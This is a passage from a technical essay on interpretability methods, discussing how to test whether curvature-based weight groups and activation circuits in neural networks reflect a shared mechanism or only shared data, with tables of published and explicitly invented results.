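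Maps based on the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel changed substantially, as did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, also changed but still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. Maps from integrated gradients and from the product of gradient and input changed mainly in sign. The digit remained clearly visible, so an analyst could have mistaken these maps for explanations of a working classifier.

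Adebayo and colleagues attribute the visible digit to the input. When a map multiplies the gradient by the pixel value, a black background stays at zero whatever the network has learned. Something similar can happen when comparing weights and circuits, since a component with no activity on a dataset has zero curvature and no ablation effect. The Fisher trace and the KL divergence are also never negative, so they resemble the unsigned maps, in which changes caused by retraining are easier to miss.

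*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that weight-randomisation test results depend on the distribution of images. To control for this, it used images containing more than one object, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original weight test, passed this version.

The same design would avoid the main problem with random labels, because both networks see the same images but each learns a real rule instead of memorising. If, when the digit determined the label, the steep weight groups and the circuits both moved to the components that process the digit, the inputs alone could not explain the move. The drive on those components would probably change too, so the design could not separate the effect of the mechanism from the effect of its drive.

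### K-FAC curvature and memorisation

Merullo and colleagues used random labels in a third way, by corrupting only some of the training set. They wanted to separate the weights a network uses to recite memorised data from those it uses for general computation. They studied two open language models, the 7-billion-weight and 1-billion-weight versions of OLMo-2, and an image classifier with 86 million weights. They trained the classifier on ImageNet for 300 epochs with random labels on 10% of the images. It reached 68.7% accuracy on new images, compared with 77.2% for a version trained without corrupted labels.

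They calculated the K-FAC matrices for the MLPs on the same 20 million tokens for the language models and on 10,000 training images for the classifier. They drew the labels for the gradients from each model's own predictions, so the result approximates the model Fisher. The corrupted labels could therefore affect the curvature only by changing the weights during training.

Earlier studies had found that the loss on a single memorised example is sharply curved. Merullo and colleagues argue that memorisation should nevertheless appear among the flat directions when curvature is averaged over a dataset, because each memorised example depends on different directions. For instance, over 1,000 examples, a direction with a curvature of 1 on every example has an average curvature of 1, while a direction with a curvature of 50 on one memorised example and 0 on the others has an average of only 0.05.

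To test this, they compared how strongly memorised and other inputs activate different bands of directions. At the input to one MLP in the 7-billion-weight model, activations in the flattest half of the directions were 23.1% stronger on memorised text than on other text, while those in the steepest tenth were 26% stronger on the other text. In the last layer of the image classifier, correctly labelled images activated the steepest tenth more than twice as strongly as images with memorised random labels.

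Shared data may explain part of the language-model result. For this test, the researchers used the eigenvectors of the activation matrix $A$, which are the directions in which activations on the 20 million tokens vary most. Ordinary text resembles that sample, so its activations will tend to be strong in those directions. Memorised passages, such as web-page boilerplate or lists of numbers, are often unusual, so their activations might be weaker there even if the model had not memorised them. Unusual text that the model can't recite would be a useful control.

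The image classifier provides a better test because of its random labels. If the images with corrupted labels were chosen at random, they have the same distribution as the others, so the gap must come from training on the wrong labels rather than from differences in the pixels. But penalising large weights more strongly during training usually widened the gap, so it is not a result of the data alone.

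The researchers then removed the flat directions. They rewrote each weight matrix in terms of the K-FAC eigenvectors, kept enough of the steepest directions to account for a fixed share of the total curvature (60% in the language model and 75% in the classifier), and set the rest to zero. For comparison, they removed the weakest singular vectors of the weight matrices, which requires no data. In the language models they also tried BalancedSubnet, a method that uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to remove. The next table gives the results for the classifier and the larger language model.

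| Measure | Before | K-FAC | Singular vectors | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: random labels still predicted | 81.6% | 3.5% | 3.5% | – |
| Classifier: true labels predicted for the same images | 10.5% | 66.5% | 58.9% | – |
| Classifier: accuracy on new images | 67.0% | 71.7% | 67.8% | – |
| Language model: training passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Language model: historical quotes recited exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 17.5% | 60.0% |
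| Language model: perplexity (lower is better) | 19.04 | 22.84 | 22.49 | 23.59 |

The second row is the most informative. After the edit, the classifier gave the true label for two thirds of the images whose random labels it had memorised. The network evidently still had the general mechanism for recognising these images, but the memorised labels had been overriding it. Because this result comes from changing the weights rather than correlating two scores, it is causal evidence that the steep and flat groups have different functions.

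The evidence that curvature itself was necessary is weaker. In the larger language model, removing singular vectors, which uses no inputs, worked almost as well as the K-FAC edit. In the smaller model, it left 39.6% of the quotes intact, compared with 27.7% for K-FAC. Merullo and colleagues suggest, but did not directly test, that weight matrices may be most sensitive along the main directions of their input activations. This would resemble the alignment that Maennel and colleagues found in first layers. The K-FAC edit also needed some knowledge of memorisation, because the researchers used known memorised examples to choose which layers to edit.

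The flat group contains more than memorised passages. After the edit, the larger language model kept 95% to 106% of its original performance on logical reasoning, 74% to 86% on recalling facts without a source, and 66% to 74% on mathematics. In one word problem, it wrote out the same steps as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edit barely affected recall of common facts, such as a country's largest city, but accuracy on the names of company chief executives fell by 78%.

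Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language account of the study, describes flat directions as holding memorised content "and other rarely-used patterns". The paper also acknowledges that they might contain precise and sophisticated structure. A direction can also look flat because the sample rarely requires it, so low average curvature is not evidence that a mechanism is absent.

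If someone uses arithmetic problems to find an arithmetic circuit and compares it with the steepest weight group calculated from general text, the overlap might be low even though both results are correct. Recalculating the curvature on arithmetic problems would probably make the directions used for arithmetic steeper and raise the overlap, with no change in the network. This is still a prediction, because Merullo and colleagues compared their groups with behaviour on different tasks, not with circuits.

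## Combining the controls in one test

Each control in the earlier sections changes one thing, such as the sample, the kind of data, the weights or the labels. Researchers have run these controls on different networks with different scores, so their results can't be combined into an estimate for any single comparison. A design that varies both the data and the training could provide that estimate. No published study seems to have run the full design on weight groups and activation circuits, so the numbers in the first example below are invented.

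### Two datasets and two networks

Choose two datasets, $P$ and $Q$, on which a trained network shows the same behaviour. For example, $P$ might contain synthetic bracket strings and $Q$ source code. Then take an untrained network with the same architecture. In each network, calculate a curvature score and a circuit score, such as the effect of zero-ablation, for every component on both datasets. This gives four agreement scores per network:

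| | Circuit on $P$ | Circuit on $Q$ |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature on $P$ | matched | crossed |
| Curvature on $Q$ | crossed | matched |

The test takes one average over the two matched scores and another over the two crossed scores. Every set of measurements contributes once to each average, so a dataset that gives noisy measurements affects both.

Even the matched comparisons should use one sample for curvature and another for the circuit, because errors from a shared sample can add to the agreement. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) found a similar problem in two scores for how hard an image is to learn. When both scores came from the same training run, their errors had a correlation of 0.28, so Li and Ni compared scores from different runs.

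Suppose the averages are as follows (invented numbers):

| Network | Matched | Crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Untrained | 0.35 | 0.02 |

The trained network's matched score then splits into four parts:

$$0.60 = \underbrace{0.02}_{\text{neither}} + \underbrace{(0.20-0.02)}_{\text{training}} + \underbrace{(0.35-0.02)}_{\text{shared data}} + \underbrace{(0.60-0.20-0.35+0.02)}_{\text{both together}}$$

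- The 0.02 is agreement without training or shared data, so it comes from the architecture and the scoring. For example, both methods may rank large components above small ones.
- The next part, 0.18, is agreement that training added and that survives a change of data. This is the best evidence for a shared mechanism, although training may also have given some components large activations on both datasets.
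- Shared data without any training accounts for 0.33.
- The remaining 0.07 is extra matched agreement that appears only after training. It may come from a mechanism that the network uses on one dataset but not the other.

These parts are uncertain. If each score were a single correlation across 144 components, with independent errors, the standard errors would be about 0.15 for the 0.07 and 0.12 for the 0.18. The errors are not fully independent, because each measurement enters two scores. Repeating the test with several trained and several untrained networks, and treating each network as one observation, would give a better estimate of the uncertainty.

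The design compares components at one point in training, because comparing their curves over training would bring back the shared trends described earlier. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found that the median rank correlation between pairs of components was 0.91 for Fisher-trace curves and 0.47 for ablation curves.

### What the arithmetic assumes

The split assumes that shared data adds as much agreement to a trained network as to an untrained one. In the trained network, one can observe only that the matched score is 0.40 higher than the crossed score. Dividing that 0.40 into 0.33 and 0.07 relies on a figure from the untrained network.

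Training could easily change that figure. If it redirected activity so that shared data alone added only 0.10, the part that depends on both training and the dataset would be 0.30 instead of 0.07, even though all four measured scores would be the same. If training instead made the components' drive more sensitive to the inputs, 0.07 would be too high.

Correlations also have a maximum of 1, so equally strong causes may not raise them by equal amounts. Statisticians often use Fisher's transformation, $z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$, which stretches the scale near 1. On that scale the trained matched score is 0.69 and the last part is 0.14, or 21% of the total, compared with 12% on the original scale. Neither scale is clearly right, so a small final part is weak evidence even if the measurements are precise.

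A low crossed score may only mean that the network solves the task differently on $Q$, so researchers should check that each circuit still works on the other dataset. If $P$ and $Q$ share a property that drives both measurements, a third dataset that lacks this property would help. A network trained on shuffled labels could form a third row of the table, since it contains changes that training makes in response to the inputs alone.

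### How reliability limits crossed agreement

As explained for untrained networks, when two measurements have independent errors, their expected correlation can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities (each one's correlation with a repeat of itself on a fresh sample). This limit always applies to crossed scores. A matched score from a single sample can exceed it because the two measurements share errors, so noise alone can make matched agreement higher than crossed agreement.

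The ceiling can be low. In *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, Basavaraj and Kumar (2026) removed the part of each attention head's output that points along the head's own value vector (what the head passes on from the current token). They measured the resulting change in loss, along with a structural measure, the cosine between the output and the value vector, on two separate halves of their data with 64 documents each.

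| Model | Reliability of loss effect | Reliability of cosine | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.795 | 0.997 | 0.890 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.419 | 0.994 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.531 | 0.991 | 0.726 |

Almost all the noise comes from the intervention. Removing a whole head usually has a larger effect than removing one direction of its output, so ordinary ablation may be more reliable, but researchers should measure whether it is.

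The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the ceiling. In Pythia-160M, the cosine and the loss effect had a rank correlation of 0.149, and dividing by 0.645 gives 0.231. Basavaraj and Kumar call this value only a diagnostic, because the correlation used the average of both halves while the reliabilities describe one half. The Spearman–Brown formula, $\rho_2 = 2\rho_1/(1+\rho_1)$, estimates the reliability of the average. It raises the reliability of 0.419 to 0.59 and the ceiling to 0.77, so the corrected correlation is closer to 0.19.

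Differences in reliability can reverse the conclusions of the combined design. The next table adds invented reliabilities to the earlier scores.

| Network | Reliability of curvature, circuit | Ceiling | Matched, corrected | Crossed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| Untrained | 0.7, 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.05 |

The part of the agreement that training added and that persists when the data changes rises slightly, from 0.18 to 0.22, while the last part falls from 0.07 to −0.34. The untrained network's matched score had looked low only because its ablation effects were noisy.

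Correcting a correlation for unreliability is risky when a reliability is low. Li and Ni applied the standard formula to two difficulty scores within each of 100 image classes, and in 70 classes the result was above 1 or below −1. The largest was about 24,000, because some estimated reliabilities were close to zero. They also proved that, when both estimated reliabilities are positive, the correction's expected squared error is infinite, even if the correlation and the reliabilities come from separate training runs. They propose correcting only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by cautiously high estimates of them. In simulations with 500 units, this reduced the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048.

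Another option is to report the uncorrected correlation next to its ceiling, as *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) does when comparing models with people. The ceiling also helps interpret a correlation near zero. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) calculates that, with its reliabilities on one benchmark, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as at least 0.22, so noise can't explain the near-zero correlations it found.

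Researchers must estimate these reliabilities within one distribution. Using correlations between different distributions, such as synthetic strings and ordinary text, would correct for the dependence on data that the crossed design is meant to detect. Li and Ni similarly distinguish conditions to average over, such as random seeds, from conditions to report separately, such as the number of solved examples in a prompt.

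### Adjusting for the inputs statistically

A researcher could also try to subtract the influence of the inputs instead of changing them. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) does this when comparing the activations of two networks. The usual method calculates how similar every pair of examples is in each network, then compares the two resulting matrices, $K_1$ and $K_2$. Images with similar pixels tend to have similar activations in almost any network, so the matrices can match for that reason alone.

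The researchers calculated a third matrix, $K_0$, from the inputs themselves, and subtracted the multiple of it that best fits each network's matrix:

$$\tilde K_1 = K_1 - \hat\alpha_1 K_0, \qquad \tilde K_2 = K_2 - \hat\alpha_2 K_0 .$$

They then compared what was left. In the first layer of two image classifiers with heavily randomised weights, the similarity fell from 0.99 to 0.43. For a trained classifier and a copy trained further on other images, it fell from 0.95 to 0.72. The random pair therefore looked more alike than the trained pair before the adjustment, but less alike after it.

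The adjustment worked less well in deeper layers. Cui and colleagues tested whether each measure could tell 50 pairs of trained networks from pairs of random ones. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, the adjusted measure identified every trained pair, while the original identified none or 28%, depending on how the researchers randomised the weights. From the fifth block on, neither measure identified more than 4% of the trained pairs. One possible reason is that the adjustment assumes the inputs' influence is linear and additive, which is less plausible after many nonlinear layers. Another is that networks trained on different images really differ in those layers.

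Weight groups and circuits need a different version, because the things being compared are components instead of examples. If $x$ is each component's drive, $c$ its curvature and $a$ its ablation effect, the simplest adjusted score is a partial correlation:

$$r_{ca\cdot x} = \frac{r_{ca}-r_{cx}r_{ax}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{cx}^2)(1-r_{ax}^2)}} .$$

For groupings, one could build a matrix of similarities between components and subtract a third matrix, as Cui and colleagues did.

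The equivalent of $K_0$ is hard to find. Pixels don't determine which of a layer's heads will have the strongest drive. Averaging over many untrained networks doesn't help either, because heads in the same layer are interchangeable before training and so have the same average score. Subtracting that average would remove only differences between layers and types of component. To adjust for differences between heads, researchers have to measure the drive in the trained network, where it partly reflects what the network has learned.

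Controlling for how strongly the text drives each component may remove the effect of the mechanism itself. Suppose, for illustration, that the correlations are 0.60 between curvature and ablation, 0.8 between drive and curvature, and 0.7 between drive and ablation. The partial correlation between curvature and ablation, controlling for drive, is then 0.09, whether or not drive is part of the mechanism. This is the right answer if the text happens to drive some components strongly for reasons unrelated to the task. But if training built an induction head, and its large outputs on repeated text are how it performs the task, then drive is a step between the mechanism and the two scores, and controlling for it removes a real effect.

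The same can happen with groupings. If two inputs usually occur together, training may well produce a unit that adds them, and subtracting input similarity would also remove the evidence for that unit. A score that stays high after this adjustment is useful evidence, but a drop to zero doesn't rule out a mechanism. Changing the data avoids this problem because it separates the inputs from the mechanism by experiment rather than by subtraction.

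### Selecting and testing on separate data

Every comparison involves choices such as the cut-off for a steep direction, the units of the weights, the layers to include and the size of the circuit. If a researcher makes these choices by looking for high agreement, the agreement measured on the same data will be too high. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, call this double dipping. Their rule is that selection and testing need independent data, unless the test statistic is independent of the selection criterion when there is no real effect.

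Kriegeskorte and colleagues demonstrated the problem with brain scans of people who judged pictures of objects. They first used all the scans to select the points in one brain region whose response differed significantly between any two conditions. They then trained a simple classifier on half of the scans and tested it on the other half. It identified both the kind of object and the judgement the person was making with over 90% accuracy. The same analysis gave equivalent results on random numbers. When they selected the points without using the test half, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the judgement also fell to chance, but accuracy for the kind of object fell only to about 75%. Of the 134 brain-imaging papers they examined from five journals in 2008, 57 contained at least one analysis that used the same data for selection and testing, though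 they didn't conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong.

Splitting the data only at the testing stage was not enough, because the selection had already used both halves. A researcher who picks components using the full dataset and then runs the crossed design on $P$ and $Q$ would make the same mistake.

In a neural network, testing on new text may not be enough either. Suppose a researcher scores the curvature of 144 components in 20 ways that have no real relation to each other or to the ablation effects. The highest of the 20 correlations with those effects will average about 0.16, almost as large as the 0.18 in the invented example. This chance match comes from the components of one particular network, so it will appear again on new text. To remove it, the researcher has to choose the scoring method in one network and test it in another trained from a different random seed. Ji and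 colleagues followed good practice by leaving the checkpoints they used to choose their settings out of their statistics, but all the checkpoints came from one training run.

Using data twice is not always wrong. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues against the general claim that it is, and Kriegeskorte and colleagues' rule allows exceptions. For example, the choice to restrict the comparison to attention heads because MLPs have many more weights doesn't depend on the agreement score.

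*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) describes a different kind of circularity, in which researchers present a known fact as a new discovery. It recommends testing discoveries against benchmark models that already include what is known. For weight groups and circuits, such a benchmark would be a random network that keeps the known influences on agreement, including the sizes of components, their layers and the norms of the trained weights.

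### Measurements that need little or no data

Shared inputs could not produce the agreement if one of the two measurements used no data. K-composition, described earlier, uses no data because it compares only two heads' write and read weights. One could test whether heads linked by high K-composition also fall into the same weight group. The inputs would still affect the curvature, but not the K-composition scores.

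However, it isn't possible to tell from the weights alone which connections the network uses. Two heads may have a strong connection that matters only on rare text, or one that another component cancels out. Random networks also have some strong connections by chance, so the comparison still needs an untrained baseline.

Another approach is to push a layer's activations in many directions and measure how much the output changes. Some interpretability researchers hope this will reveal the directions a model uses, because the directions to test can be chosen without a dataset. If pushing in some directions changes the output much more than pushing the same distance in random directions, the model probably uses them.

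The method still needs an input to produce the activations in the first place. For small pushes, it also measures something that K-FAC already contains. Adding a small vector $\delta$ to a layer's output changes the predictions by an average KL divergence of

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^\top G\,\delta, \qquad G=\mathbb{E}[gg^\top],$$

and $G$ is one of the two matrices from which K-FAC builds its weight groups. Some agreement between the two would therefore be true by definition. The pushes do avoid the other matrix, $A$, which records how activations vary across the dataset. Larger pushes go beyond this approximation and would be a more independent test. Researchers could also start from random strings of tokens or from text the model has generated, and check whether the same directions stand out.

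### Planted mechanisms

With a planted mechanism, researchers know the right answer in advance, so they can check whether the two methods agree on the mechanism or on a pattern in the data.

A linear model shows what such a test would involve. Let $b_j$ be the vector of weights from input $j$ to the outputs, and multiply each input by an adjustable gain. With noise of variance 1 in each output, the Fisher entry linking the gains of inputs $j$ and $k$ is

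$$F_{jk} = \Sigma_{jk}\,(b_j\cdot b_k).$$

The first factor is how the inputs correlate in the data, and the second is how much their weights overlap. The extra effect of ablating both inputs together, beyond the sum of their separate effects, is also the product of these two factors, so the two methods agree exactly in this model.

In the earlier example, inputs usually occur in the pairs {1,2} and {3,4}, but the mechanism combines {1,3} and {2,4}. The table gives invented values for the two kinds of pair.

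| Pairs | Input correlation | Weight overlap | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} and {3,4}, from the data | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| {1,3} and {2,4}, from the mechanism | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |

Both methods find the planted pairs here. If the correlation within the planted pairs drops below about 0.11, both return the pairs from the data instead. The agreement score is 1 in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing which pairs were planted. If the planted pairs are completely uncorrelated, neither method can detect them. Researchers running a planted test should therefore cover a range of input correlations and report where the methods switch from one set of pairs to the other.

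Researchers could also plant different mechanisms for the same function in two networks. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) notes that equal predictions "leave the allowed local changes undetermined". Both networks would have the same inputs and outputs, so any difference between their weight groups would have to come from how they compute the function.

Larger test networks already exist. Tracr converts programs into transformer weights, and InterpBench supplies partly synthetic transformers with known circuits. Even a known circuit can be hard to compare with a weight group. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ten InterpBench networks and needed to describe each circuit by its connections, but InterpBench lists circuits by their components. For one network, a direct translation gave 30 connections, but reproducing the original computation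 took 587. The overlap with a weight group could depend heavily on which description a researcher used.

### When the reference circuit is wrong

For most behaviours in real language models, no one knows the true mechanism, so researchers choose a circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how well it reproduces the model's output when they replace the signals from everything outside it. Geng and colleagues tested whether the more faithful of two equal-sized circuits is also the better one. They used tasks with known or previously studied circuits, including four in pretrained language models, such as predicting which of two people in a sentence receives an object.

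They scored each circuit's faithfulness on one set of prompts by the KL divergence from the full model's predictions. On separate prompts, they measured how often the circuit matched the full model's answer or, in one task, how often it answered correctly. Both tests replaced the missing signals with activations from other prompts. They counted a pair of circuits as misranked if the one with higher faithfulness did worse on the separate prompts.

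For the four language-model tasks, the share of misranked pairs depended on the program that had found the circuits:

| Discovery method | Pairs misranked | Average loss from choosing the worse circuit |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 points |

The losses are mostly small, so many of these errors involve circuits that behave almost equally well. But two such circuits can contain different connections, and a weight group may match one much better than the other. The errors were more frequent when the replacement signals were zeros, at 38% to 44% of pairs. The higher error rate doesn't directly undermine zero-ablation rankings of components, like the one in Pythia-1B, because removing a single component leaves the rest of the network intact.

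Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to the replaced signals, which give the circuit's components inputs they wouldn't normally receive. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the full model's original signals. In 96 pairs, the circuit that had done better on the separate prompts then scored higher on faithfulness. In 60, restoring about 5% of the groups of replaced connections was enough. They acknowledge that their measure of behaviour is also limited, because a circuit can give the same answers as the model without containing its mechanism.

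A wrong circuit would usually agree less with a correct weight group. But it could also raise matched agreement, because the replacement signals come from the circuit inputs. If those inputs favour the wrong components in both measurements, the two results will share the same error. To allow for this, researchers could keep every circuit that performs about equally well on separate prompts, score each against the weight group, and report the range of scores.

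Some reference circuits combine several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples by which connections matter for each one, then finding a separate circuit for each group. The crossed design could use these groups of examples in place of a single mixed dataset. Because the grouping already uses measurements of the network's connections, researchers should define the groups on one set of examples and calculate agreement on another.
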